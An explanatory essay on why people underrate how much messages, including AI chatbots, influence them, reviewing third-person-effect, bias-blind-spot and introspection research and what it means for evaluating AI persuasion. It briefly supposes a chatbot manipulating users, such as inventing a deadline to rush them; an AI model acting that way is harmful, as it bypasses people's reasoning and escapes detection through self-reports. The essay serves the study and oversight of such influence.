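# Why people underrate their own susceptibility to AI persuasion, and what that means for oversight

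## The third-person effect and the bias blind spot

The third-person effect is people's tendency to think a message influences others more than it influences them. The bias blind spot is their tendency to see biases in other people's judgement more readily than in their own. Communication researchers have studied the third-person effect since the early 1980s, mostly with advertising, news and political campaigns, and social psychologists described the bias blind spot in 2002. Both findings matter for AI systems because the easiest way to learn whether a chatbot changes minds is to ask its users, who may underestimate its influence on them.

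In an invented example, a woman whose city will soon vote on a congestion charge asks a chatbot to explain the proposal. She would have rated her support at 40 out of 100 before the conversation, and she rates it at 55 afterwards. When a friend asks whether the chatbot talked her into it, she says no, it gave her some facts and she made up her own mind. But she worries that a chatbot could sway her neighbours, because she thinks they believe anything they read.

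She is sincere, and she may be right. A newspaper article may have swayed her that same afternoon, or her opinion may already have been changing. She can't tell from memory, because she never lived through the same week without the chatbot.

### Actual and perceived influence

Her answer to her friend reports perceived influence, which is how much a person says a message affected them or would affect someone else. Actual influence is the difference the message made to what people believe or do. Nobody can observe that difference for one person, since she cannot both have the conversation and not have it. Researchers therefore compare groups.

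Suppose 1,000 residents of her city agree to take part in a study. For each of them the researchers toss a coin. Heads means a conversation with the chatbot about the congestion charge, and tails means a conversation with the same chatbot about cooking. The people who talk about cooking are the control group, and the coin toss is random assignment. Because a coin has no connection with anyone's age, politics or trust in machines, the two groups start out alike on average, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. The newspaper article and the ordinary drift of opinion reach both groups equally. If average support then stands at 52 in the chatbot group and 46 in the control group, the best estimate is:

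actual influence ≈ 52 − 46 = 6 points

That is an average. It would be the same if everyone had moved by six points or if one person in ten had moved by sixty and the rest not at all, so we can't tell from it whether this particular woman moved. But the reason for measuring it this way is that the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own gullibility.

The six points also don't show how the chatbot moved people. Persuasion here means influence intended to change what a person believes or does, whether by fair or unfair means. Harmful manipulation is persuasion that works by getting around or weakening a person's ability to reason. A chatbot that gives accurate traffic figures and one that invents a deadline to rush people might both move people by six points, so the size of an effect and its fairness need to be measured separately. The woman's "no" could be about either. She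 may mean that the chatbot didn't change her opinion, or that it did, but for good reasons, which she doesn't count as being swayed.

### Davison's hypothesis

*The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983), by the sociologist W. Phillips Davison, begins with a war story he learned of in 1949 or 1950. Around the battle for the Pacific island of Iwo Jima, Japan aimed leaflets at Black American soldiers. It claimed to have no quarrel with them and urged them to surrender or desert. Davison found no sign that the leaflets affected the soldiers, but the army withdrew the unit the next day. He thought the unit's white officers had reacted to what they feared the leaflets would do to other people.

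His hypothesis has two parts. The first is that members of an audience will expect a persuasive message to affect others more than it affects them. The second is that they may act on that expectation, which gives the message consequences even if it never persuades its intended readers.

Davison's evidence was slight. He ran four informal surveys, each answered by 25 to 35 people. He asked how much a campaign theme had influenced New Yorkers' votes for governor, how much television advertising had influenced children, how much the results of early presidential primaries would influence people's votes, and how much campaign messages would influence their choice of president. In each survey, respondents on average rated the influence on others higher than the influence on themselves (or, for the advertising, on themselves as children). Davison described the surveys as small experiments, but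 they had no control group and measured only perceived influence, not actual influence.

Davison also went back to two opinion surveys from 1945, in a passage that the blog post *The Third Person Effect* reproduces. In both, nearly four in five Americans said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitude to Jews in the United States. In one of them, over half the respondents expected other people's attitudes to change, for better or worse. This mismatch led Davison to ask whether people overestimate the effects on others or underestimate the effects on themselves.

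The evidence for the hypothesis's claim about action is weaker than the evidence for its claim about perception. In *Another Point of View*, a 40-year retrospective by Schmierbach, Andsager and colleagues (2023), Benjamin Lyons and Ye Sun point out that Davison supported the claim about action with anecdotes alone. They also note that later researchers found correlations of only about 0.11 to 0.15 between the perceived difference and behaviour such as support for restricting a message.

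### How large the gap is, and when it reverses

The evidence on perception is plentiful. Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the third-person perception*, pooled 372 effect sizes from 106 studies in 60 papers. Each effect size measured the self–other gap, which is perceived influence on others minus perceived influence on oneself, on a common scale so that studies with different questionnaires could be combined. They found that the gap was robust and did not change with variations in research procedure. It did change with how desirable the influence seemed, how vulnerable the others were, how much they resembled the respondent, and whether they were a likely audience for the message.

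The measure here is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread around their average. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, a *d* of 0.83 is a gap of about a point and a quarter. If the self-ratings and the ratings of others form two bell curves of equal width, the average rating of others is higher than about 80% of the self-ratings. That is a large difference between averages for survey research, but the curves still overlap a good deal, and many individuals see little or no gap.

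Sun and colleagues found an average *d* of 0.86 for messages that it is undesirable to be influenced by, 0.65 for ambiguous messages, and −0.17 for desirable ones, such as appeals against violence. The negative value means that people claimed to be influenced more than others, which researchers call a first-person effect. But its confidence interval, the range of values compatible with the data, included zero, so the reversal might have been due to chance.

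Moser, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *The first-person effect*, suspected that the pool of "desirable" messages was too mixed to show a reversal. For example, a listener who agrees with prosocial rap lyrics but can't stand rap may report no influence because of their taste in music. Advertisements are mainly meant to persuade, so Moser and colleagues reanalysed only the advertising studies in the 2008 data. They then took the studies of public service announcements from a second meta-analysis, by Martin Eisend. These announcements are non-profit messages for a social cause, such as warnings against drink-driving.

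| Type of message | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesirable advertising | 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.94 | 27 |
| Ambiguous advertising | 0.53 | 0.27 to 0.79 | 5 |
| Desirable advertising | −0.47 | −0.70 to −0.24 | 7 |
| Public service announcements | −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.04 | 33 |

The third-person effect reverses when being influenced is to a person's credit. When an advertisement urges parents to spend more time with their children, for example, people claim to be moved more than others are. A general belief that the public is gullible, or that persuasion happens to other people, can't by itself explain this reversal, because it would lead people to rate others as more influenced by every message. Self-flattery can explain both the usual effect and its reversal, because both answers reflect well on the person giving them. That makes it a good candidate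 for one cause among several.

The evidence for the reversal is limited. The −0.47 rests on seven effect sizes and 736 people. The −0.16 rests on more studies, but Moser and colleagues reached it by dropping studies they judged unsuitable after reading them, with the data files already in hand. Eisend's own figure for public service announcements was −0.09. Moser and colleagues also calculated the −0.16 with a method for change scores, so it may not be quite comparable with the −0.47. Some of the exclusions are easy to defend, because people who admit that a worthy campaign changed their habits also admit that those habits needed changing, which is hardly flattering. Still, the third-person effect for undesirable messages is much larger and more consistent than the first-person effect for desirable ones.

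Müller and Scherr's *Reducing the Bias* reports an experiment with 431 people in which some participants took another person's perspective before rating a message. This narrowed the gap for an undesirable message but did not change the reversed gap for a desirable one. If one motive drove both patterns in the same way, we might expect the exercise to shrink both gaps.

### Whose estimate is wrong

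None of this yet proves that anyone is mistaken, since a person who thinks others are easier to sway may be correct. *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* reports surveys in two midwestern cities in which almost 90% of respondents judged that the mass media influenced them less than others. Even a majority that large could be right, because a small minority who are very easily swayed could raise the average enough to put most people below it.

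A gap between the average self-rating and the average rating of others is harder to explain without error. If the "others" are the same kind of people as those in the sample, and everyone rates both themselves and the others accurately, the two averages must be equal, because both equal the average influence in the same population. A persistent gap therefore means that at least some of the ratings are wrong. This argument fails if the two populations differ, as when students at a selective university rate the general public, or if people use the scale differently for themselves.

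The gap alone also doesn't show which estimate is wrong, which was Davison's question, because subtracting one rating from the other discards the ratings themselves. Someone who rates the effect on themselves as 2 and on others as 4 has the same gap as someone who answers 5 and 7. For anyone using self-reports to detect influence, underestimating the effect on oneself is the error that matters, since overestimating the effect on others wouldn't make those reports less accurate.

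To tell the errors apart, researchers need to measure actual influence as well as perceived influence. Patrick Meirick, another contributor to the retrospective by Schmierbach and colleagues, describes how S. Chung and others tried to do this in 2018. Chung's team gave people the results of an opinion poll, measured how their opinions changed between two interviews, and compared the change with what the same people said about the poll's influence on themselves and on others. They found both errors. People who had moved towards the poll result thought others had moved that way more than they themselves had, when in fact others had moved less. People who had moved against it made the matching mistake.

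That is closer to the evidence an evaluator would want, but the method itself produces part of the result. Sorting people by the direction in which their opinions moved selects those who moved further that way than average. Opinions also change between two interviews for many reasons, and a before-and-after comparison cannot remove those changes without a control group.

### The bias blind spot

The other body of research is about bias in a person's own judgement, which, unlike the influence of a message, has no outside source.

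*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) begins with three surveys. In the first, 24 Stanford students read neutral descriptions of eight biases, such as taking credit for success and blaming failure on circumstances. They rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). On average, they rated themselves 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Stanford students might reasonably expect to reason better than the average American, so in the second survey 30 students compared themselves with their classmates. A smaller gap remained, 5.05 against 5.85, though it was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases taken individually.

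The second survey also included three weaknesses that people tend to notice in themselves sooner or later: procrastination, fear of public speaking, and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a job will take). The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these, 5.68 against 5.05, though a difference of that size could be chance. So people don't claim to be better at everything. The pattern was the same in a third survey, of a less select group, 76 travellers at San Francisco airport. They saw themselves as less prone than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice or embarrassing to have, and about equally prone to the rest. The biases that are hard to notice were mostly also the embarrassing ones, so Pronin and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two traits.

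The next study tested whether a warning would help. In it, 91 students rated themselves against other Stanford students on six traits, three good and three bad, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70 to 80% of people do this, and were asked how an accurate, objective measure would compare with their own ratings. Only 24% of the 79 said it would be less favourable. Another 63% said their ratings were accurate, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

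Some of those students were surely right about themselves, though the study can't show which ones. But Pronin and colleagues could estimate the maximum number. If the 91 students were typical of Stanford students, about half would truly be better than average, so at most 46 of the 79 had a valid claim. Sixty of the 79 denied any bias. At least 14 students had therefore just shown the bias and read a description of it, yet still said it had not affected them. Describing a bias to people evidently does little to correct it, even when they are told that the bias is normal and invited to admit it.

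In their last study, Pronin and colleagues used random assignment, which let them compare actual influence with perceived influence. Twenty pairs of students took a made-up test of "social intelligence", and the researchers randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low one. Both then rated the test's validity from 1 to 7. The high scorers gave it 4.53 and the low scorers 2.13. Because the scores were assigned at random, this difference shows that the students' scores influenced their opinions of the test.

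The averages exaggerate that difference because they cover only the 15 of 20 pairs that showed the bias. There was also no group without a score, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from high scorers rating the test more favorably and how much from low scorers rating it less favorably. And a student with good reason to think herself socially adept could reasonably treat a low score as evidence against the test.

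Next the students read about the tendency to think well of tests one has passed, looked at both scores and both ratings, and judged how much each person's score had influenced that person's view. On average, they rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves, so they admitted to some influence but saw more of it in their partner. When the question named a "self-protective" tendency instead, the difference was smaller (4.07 against 3.67) and not statistically significant. Most of the gap came from the high scorers, who saw a great deal of bias in the low scorers' criticism of the test. Since each partner had received the opposite score, the students were always judging someone who probably disagreed with them. Pronin and colleagues did not test whether people also see more bias in someone who has reached the same conclusion.

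### Which error, and whose

The woman in the congestion charge example could make either error without the other. She might tell her friend that the chatbot changed her mind but that she weighed its arguments fairly, when she had double-checked only the ones she disliked. That would be a bias blind spot with no third-person effect. Or she might admit that she judges traffic policy as a motorist would, and still deny that the conversation moved her. Researchers can check a denial of influence against a control group, but to check a claim of fairness they also need a standard for what an unbiased judgement would have been. Outside the laboratory, that is often what people disagree about.

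With AI systems, three groups make judgements of this kind. Users, whose beliefs and choices may shift, fill in the questionnaires afterwards. Developers build the systems and decide how much persuasion to allow in a product. Evaluators test whether and how a system persuades people, by reading its conversations or talking to it themselves.

There is some direct evidence about users, though it concerns a neighbouring technology, automated social media accounts. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* reports an experiment in which people rated the influence of these accounts on a five-point scale. They rated the influence on others higher than the influence on themselves, both before and after encountering bots posing as humans, and the gap was slightly wider afterwards. These ratings measure perceived influence, so on their own they cannot show that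 anyone misjudged the bots' actual influence.

Applying the argument to developers and evaluators means inferring from studies of students, air travellers and survey respondents. The closest thing to a professional sample in this early work is an anecdote from Davison, who asked West German journalists how much newspaper editorials influenced readers. They commonly told him that editorials had little effect on "people like you and me" but more effect on ordinary readers. He could find no evidence for the claim.

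## Why people misjudge how much they were influenced

The self–other gap may exist because people overrate the effect on others, because others really are easier to sway, or because people underrate the effect on themselves. An evaluator who relies on self-reports needs to know how much of the gap comes from the last cause.

If researchers measure actual and perceived influence on the same scale, they can split the gap by arithmetic:

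self–other gap = overrating of others + real difference + underrating of oneself

The gap between how much influence people perceive on others and how much they perceive on themselves is the sum of three differences: how much they overrate the influence on others (perceived minus actual), how much more others are actually influenced than they are, and how much they underrate the influence on themselves (actual minus perceived). The actual figures cancel in the sum, leaving only the difference between the two perceptions.

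Suppose the participants in a chatbot study say, on average, that the conversation moved them by 2 points and the other participants by 6. A comparison with a control group shows that it moved participants by 5 on average. There is no real difference between "self" and "others", because both groups consist of the same people. The 4-point gap arises because participants overestimated the effect on others by 1 point and underestimated the effect on themselves by 3.

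The same gap could occur when self-reports are accurate on average. If the conversation had moved people by only 2 points, the split would be 4 + 0 + 0. People can underreport how much they were influenced even when the gap is zero. If they say 2 for themselves and 2 for others when the true figure is 5, the split is −3 + 0 + 3.

### Measuring both errors at once

Douglas and Sutton (2004), in *Right about others, wrong about ourselves?*, designed three studies to separate perceived from actual attitude change. In the first, 65 psychology students in New Zealand rated six statements about gun control from 1 to 7 and guessed how their classmates would rate them. A week later they read an extract from a pro-gun website and rated the same statements four more times, giving their own view and their classmates' view, both now and before reading. Perceived change is the "now" rating minus the "before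 reading" rating. Actual change is a student's own "now" rating minus the one they gave a week earlier.

The other two studies used a control group that read nothing, so actual influence was the difference between readers and non-readers. In one, with 87 participants, the readers saw a text arguing that burning fossil fuels does not harm the climate. In the other, with 92 friends and relatives of students, the text argued the opposite. Douglas and Sutton (2008), in *The hidden impact of conspiracy theories*, repeated the control-group design with 96 British students, half of whom read material suggesting that Princess Diana's death was no accident.

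The last two columns below apply the split to their published averages.

| Message | Perceived change, self | Perceived change, others | Actual change | Overrating of others | Underrating of oneself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against gun control | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.45 | −0.12 | 0.38 |
| In favour of fossil fuels | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Against fossil fuels | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
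| Diana conspiracy theories | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.93 | −0.22 | 0.78 |

In every study, people made their larger error by underrating the effect on themselves. The students who read about Diana reported only about a sixth of the change measured against the control group. None of the errors about others was statistically significant, and in two studies people slightly underrated the effect on others too.

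But the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. In the studies with a control group, underrating is (now − control) − (now − recalled). The "now" ratings cancel, leaving the recalled attitude minus the control group's attitude. Douglas and Sutton report direct tests of that difference. It was only marginally significant for the text in favour of fossil fuels (*p* = 0.07) and not significant for the text against them. Their other tests of underrating gave stronger results, but the difference being tested was arithmetically the same.

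That leaves the gun control and Diana studies as clear evidence that people underrate how much they were influenced, and two more results that point the same way. But the gun control study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from something other than the text, such as having already answered the questionnaire once.

The gun control students were roughly right about how far their classmates had moved, but only because they had revised their estimate of where those classmates began. Before reading anything, they put their classmates at 3.75 on the scale, when the class average was 2.67. After reading, they put their classmates at 3.79 but said the classmates had started at 3.46, a change of 0.33. Measured from their original estimate, the change was only 0.04.

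Studies disagree about whether people are worse at judging media influence on themselves or on others. Douglas and Sutton report that in 1991 Albert Gunther compared people who had read a newspaper article critical of a police chief with people who had not. He concluded that readers judged the article's effect on themselves more accurately than its effect on others. Gunther and Esther Thorson reached the same conclusion about advertising a year later, but an earlier experiment on defamatory news stories, by Jeremy Cohen and others, had found the reverse. All three studies used one scale for attitudes and another for perceived change. Someone who marks "+2" for how much an article changed her opinion hasn't necessarily moved two points on the attitude scale, so subtracting one number from the other doesn't give a meaningful measure of error.

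Chung's opinion-poll study, which found both errors, had a different weakness in how it sorted people. So it isn't settled whether people generally misjudge themselves or others. Douglas and Sutton suspect the answer varies with the subject. But where researchers have used one scale for everything, people have tended to underrate how much they were influenced. Psychologists have several explanations for this.

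### Misremembered attitudes

One possible explanation is that people misremember their old opinions. If we calculate underrating as Douglas and Sutton do, as the gap between the attitude people recall having had before a message and the attitude people hold without it, then people underrate the message's effect when they remember their old opinion as too close to their new one.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), a review of how well people can explain their own judgements, describes an early demonstration. In 1970 Bem and McConnell had people write an essay against their own opinion. This task often shifts the writer's opinion towards the essay, and it did so here. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the writers reported their new opinion as their old one. A control group, whose opinions had not shifted, remembered theirs correctly.

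In 1973, Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on bussing pupils to other schools to achieve racial integration. They then put together groups of three students who agreed with one another and added a fourth, who was secretly working for the researchers and argued the other side. Most of the students who had supported bussing ended up opposing it. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and reminded them that they would check it against the original answers. The former supporters recalled having opposed bussing, on average more strongly than the students who really had opposed it. None of the students said that the discussion had changed their position.

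Wolfe and Williams (2018) measured this error in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*. At the start of a semester, they asked psychology students to rate from 1 to 9 whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child, and invited 128 students with firm views to take part. Seven to eleven weeks later, each student read a text on the research, either for or against spanking. The students then rated their current belief and tried to circle the number they had originally chosen. Wolfe and Williams rescored the answers so that 1 was the firmest version of each student's original view and higher numbers were further from it.

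Students whose text contradicted their beliefs began at 2.23 and ended at 4.02, but recalled beginning at 3.58. They had moved 1.79 points and remembered moving 0.44, about a quarter as far. In a second experiment with 117 students, they moved 1.74 points and again remembered moving 0.44.

Ordinary forgetting could explain some of this, because a student who can't remember what she circled two months ago will probably guess something less extreme. But students whose text agreed with them had waited just as long, and they misremembered their old belief by only 0.42 points in each experiment, compared with 1.35 and 1.30 for students whose text contradicted them. Students were assigned their texts at random, so forgetting alone can't account for the difference. Paying attention didn't seem to help either, since students who remembered the text better were no better at remembering what they used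 to believe.

Wolfe and Williams think that people infer their past beliefs from their present ones, assuming that beliefs are fairly stable. If so, the people whose beliefs a message changed most should be the least accurate about how much it changed them. This problem affects any question that depends on a past opinion, such as "Did this change your mind?", but not "What do you think now?"

### Poor access to causes

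Even if the woman in the congestion charge example had kept a diary and knew that her support had risen from 40 to 55, she would still have to work out why. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people are aware of their judgements but often not of the process that produced them, so they settle on a cause that seems plausible.

In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position had affected their choice, almost everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance.

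In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Some of the pairs were meant to prompt particular answers later, so that a student who had learned "ocean–moon" might name Tide when asked for a detergent. The pairs raised the frequency of such answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember the pairs, but they hardly ever mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

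People also reported influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. For some students, they cut a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact. When students who had read the shortened version were shown the missing passage, they predicted much the same effect. Those who had read the full scene seem to have known no more about the description's effect than those who were only guessing, which suggests that both groups relied on a shared idea of how stories work.

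This explanation predicts that people will overlook causes that seem implausible, such as the order of options, and give too much credit to plausible ones, such as a good argument. The woman with the diary would probably credit the traffic figures, whether or not they made any difference, and overlook that the chatbot listed the benefits of the charge before the drawbacks.

Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report on, and that several of the supporting studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed one of these studies, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, they found clear evidence that people did have access to their own reasons. They wanted researchers to study when people have such access instead of whether they do. Others distinguished the thoughts that people speak aloud while working on a problem from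 the explanations they give afterwards, and defended the former as useful data.

Nisbett and Wilson conceded in advance that people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also conceded that a cue may have been only one of several things an answer depended on, in which case someone who named another cause wasn't wrong. And they acknowledged that they had deliberately looked for situations in which people would misjudge their reasons, although they were bad at predicting which ones those would be.

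A control group can show that some of the students' denials must be wrong, but it can't show which ones. The word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave one would have given it anyway. For those students, an explanation like "my mother uses Tide" may be true.

Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report accurately what influenced them when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. But they think people do this by applying a correct theory of what influences people, not by looking inward. The distinction matters little to an evaluator while the theory holds, but it matters a good deal when someone designs a system to persuade in ways that people don't expect.

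### The introspection illusion

People have poor access to what shaped their opinions, yet they tend to say that they weren't influenced rather than that they can't tell. The introspection illusion, which is the habit of trusting one's inner impressions as evidence of what caused one's judgement, can explain this confidence. A person looks inward, finds no sense of having been swayed, and concludes that nothing swayed her.

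In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), Pronin and Kugler tested whether this habit contributes to the bias blind spot. Pronin describes the experiments in her 2009 chapter for *Advances in Experimental Social Psychology*. The researchers reused the made-up test of social intelligence from Pronin's 2002 study, but told everyone they had done badly. The test-takers thought aloud about whether the test was any good, rated its validity, and then judged whether their score had biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the rating, and judged whether one had biased the other. Half the observers also heard the recording of the test-taker's thoughts.

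The observers judged bias by the test-takers' behaviour. The more harshly a test-taker had rated the test, the more bias they saw, with a correlation of 0.48 (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). For the test-takers' judgements of their own bias, the correlation was 0.17, too small to distinguish from zero. Hearing the recordings didn't change how much bias the observers saw. Distrust probably wasn't the reason, because most people in new groups of observers accepted the recordings as genuine when the researchers asked about them. Only 3 of the 27 test-takers said anything in the recordings to suggest that they suspected bias in themselves.

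With 27 people, a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one of about 0.5, so the experiment doesn't show that test-takers ignored their own behaviour entirely. In a second experiment, people rated their own traits against the average, and the contrast was similar, with a correlation of 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for the people themselves. When Pronin and Kugler asked what it would mean to be biased at a roulette table, 68% of people chose a definition about thoughts if the gambler was "you", compared with 42% if the gambler was "Linda".

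In a later experiment, Pronin and her colleagues changed the inner impression itself. Students at a selective American university read about a plan to cut the admission scores of applicants from the northeastern states, where some of the students came from. All of them read it on purple paper, and the researchers told some that other people had found the colour irritating. Among students from the Northeast, those who had heard this rated themselves as less biased against the plan than those who had not. They could blame their irritation on the paper, so they no longer took it as a sign of bias. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so the experiment needs repeating. But the researchers assigned students to the groups at random, so the result is better evidence about cause than the correlations are.

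Teaching people about the limits of introspection may help where the warning in the earlier Stanford study did not. Pronin and Kugler had students read about experiments showing how poorly people observe the causes of their own behaviour. These students no longer rated themselves as less biased than their classmates. That is encouraging, but the result concerns only the gap between their ratings of themselves and of their classmates. The students may have become more accurate about themselves or just learned what a well-informed person is supposed to say.

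If people treat not feeling manipulated as evidence that they weren't influenced, we would expect them to report influence when a message irritated or pressured them and deny it when the message was pleasant, however much it changed their views. Their answers to "Did you feel manipulated?" would then reflect how the message felt, but would be a poor measure of how much it influenced them.

### Choice blindness

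Research on choice blindness suggests that people can explain a choice without knowing where it came from, so asking for reasons may not help evaluators detect influence. In the 2005 study that named the effect, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed the swap in at most about a quarter of those rounds. In the rest, they defended a choice they had not made, and some praised details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

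Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg later did the same with moral opinions. They secretly reversed the meaning of two statements on a questionnaire after people had answered it, then asked them to explain the answers. Most people accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and many argued for it.

These experiments show that people can sincerely give a detailed reason that played no part in their choice. They don't show that people's everyday reasons are false, because nobody swaps the answers in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot. Some participants may also have noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness.

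A 1931 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson retell shows the same thing without a trick. Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold both, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to weight one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third of them mentioned the moving cord. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came to him complete, with images of monkeys swinging from trees. Maier had first shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord. All of them said this hint had helped and the swinging cord had not.

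A fluent explanation of a choice is therefore weak evidence that a message played no part in it. The psychology professor's answer was the most elaborate one recorded, but it was no more accurate than "it just dawned on me". This is only one case, but it suggests that training in psychology does not guarantee insight into one's own choices.

### Taking one's own view as accurate

People may also fail to look for an influence because they see nothing to explain. If the woman now finds the congestion charge sensible, the obvious explanation for her support is that the charge is sensible. In *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (2007), Pronin names people's conviction that their own views are sensible as a second main source of the bias blind spot, alongside the weight they give to introspection.

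People who are convinced they see a matter as it is tend to conclude that anyone who sees it differently must be badly informed or biased. *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) builds on this idea to explain why people find more bias in others than in themselves.

Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with a college teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one and cold and rigid in the other. Most students who saw the warm version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Since these features were essentially the same in both, the teacher's manner must have shaped the ratings. The students denied this, and those who saw the cold version claimed the reverse, that his irritating accent had made them like him less. The irritation seemed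 to them to come from the accent itself, so they had no reason to suspect that their dislike of him had caused it.

Pronin's chapter describes an experiment in which students in California read about ballot proposals with no obvious party slant, such as a larger maximum cargo size at the port of Los Angeles. The researchers randomly chose which party to name as each proposal's backer. The students strongly favored proposals attributed to their own party, and because the labels were random, the proposals' content couldn't explain this. Yet the students thought their party had influenced them less than observers thought it had.

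Neither experiment isolates this explanation, because people who can't observe causes, or who trust introspection too much, would give the same answers. But it leads to its own prediction, that people should describe a message that moved them as informative and keep words like "persuasive" or "slanted" for messages that didn't. If so, the users a chatbot had persuaded would be the most likely to say it gave them balanced information, and asking them would be a misleading way to detect persuasion. The experiments above did not measure this, so researchers would need to test it directly.

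### Self-flattery

The simplest explanation is that people don't like to look gullible, to others or to themselves. This fits the reversal for worthy advertisements, which people say move them more than they move others. If this were the only reason, people should overstate how much they are influenced by messages that it is good to be moved by. In research on charity, people similarly overestimated their own generosity but predicted their peers' behaviour accurately.

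Douglas and Sutton used the text against fossil fuels to test this. Readers reported more change than in the other studies, but less than the comparison with the control group implied (0.35 against 0.57). The difference was not reliable, so it doesn't show that people underrate the effect of good messages, but there was no sign that they exaggerate it. The usual reversal also didn't appear when the researchers simply asked how much the text would influence people.

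Supporters of the self-flattery explanation can reasonably reply that a reader may believe she already held the worthy opinion, which is even more flattering than having been talked into it. Readers of this text ended up at 6.20 out of 7, which left little room for movement. Douglas and Sutton also never checked whether people found the message desirable. They cite earlier work on AIDS campaigns in which people claimed to be more influenced than others only if they thought the advertisements were good or strongly believed it was right to be influenced by them.

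A stronger reason to doubt that self-flattery is the whole explanation is that people also make errors that don't flatter them. A student who names Tide as a detergent after memorising the word pair "ocean–moon" looks no better for saying she chose it because her mother uses it. Nisbett and Wilson chose most of their situations so that participants would have little reason to care about the answer, and participants still got it wrong. Motives probably change the size of the error and sometimes its direction, but removing the embarrassment from a question wouldn't make the answers accurate.

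### When people report influence correctly

People judge influence more accurately when it works through thoughts they notice. In the ballot experiment, voters wrote down their thoughts as they considered each proposal, and those who had thought about their party's position were more willing to say it had influenced them. In Pronin's airport survey, too, people did not claim to be less prone than others to biases they tend to notice in themselves, such as comparing themselves, in hard times, with people who are worse off. Someone who remembers thinking "I hadn't considered that" about an argument may well be right that it affected her.

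People also remember their old opinions adequately when nothing has changed them. The control groups in the bussing and essay experiments recalled theirs well after a week or two. Unfortunately, this means recall is most reliable for people whom the message didn't affect. People may also correctly report that they were influenced but greatly underestimate how much, as the students who read about Diana did.

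These explanations overlap, and several could contribute to a single wrong answer. But they make different predictions about which questions people will answer unreliably.

| Explanation | Prediction | Kind of question it spoils |
|---|---|---|
| Misremembered attitudes | The further people have moved, the more of the change they miss | "Did this change your mind?" or "What did you think before?" |
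| Poor access to causes | People credit plausible causes and overlook implausible ones | "Which parts of the conversation influenced you?" |
| Introspection illusion | People deny any influence that they did not feel | "Did you feel manipulated?", as a measure of influence |
| Choice blindness | People give sincere reasons that played no part in the choice | "Why did you choose this?" |
| Taking one's own view as accurate | People see a message that moved them as informative | "Was the information balanced?" |
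| Self-flattery | People admit more influence when it reflects well on them | "How much did this influence you?" |

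## Check the prediction on people who use AI

If people underrate how much AI systems influence them, experiments should find that a system influenced them more than they say it did. Several teams have tested this with chatbots, writing assistants and simpler algorithms. They have good evidence that these systems influence people. The evidence that people don't notice is weaker, and much of it depends on what the researchers asked.

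### Random moral advice

An early case dates from 21 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. For *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) had asked the chatbot several times whether it is right to sacrifice one life to save five. They kept three answers that favoured the sacrifice and three that opposed it.

They then gave 1,851 US residents a version of the trolley problem, an ethics puzzle in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, someone can divert the trolley to a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, someone can stop it only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of hitting the switch and disapprove of pushing the stranger. Before judging, each participant read one of the six answers, chosen at random. Half the versions of these answers named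 ChatGPT as the source and half named "a moral advisor".

The advice had a large effect. In the bridge version, 63% of those who read ChatGPT's advice to push said that pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice not to. When the same text was attributed to the moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. Advice shifted judgements in the switch version too. Krügel and colleagues treat the two sources as about equally influential, but in the bridge version the gap was 38 points for ChatGPT and 55 for the moral advisor, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). Knowing that the advice came from a chatbot may have protected people a little.

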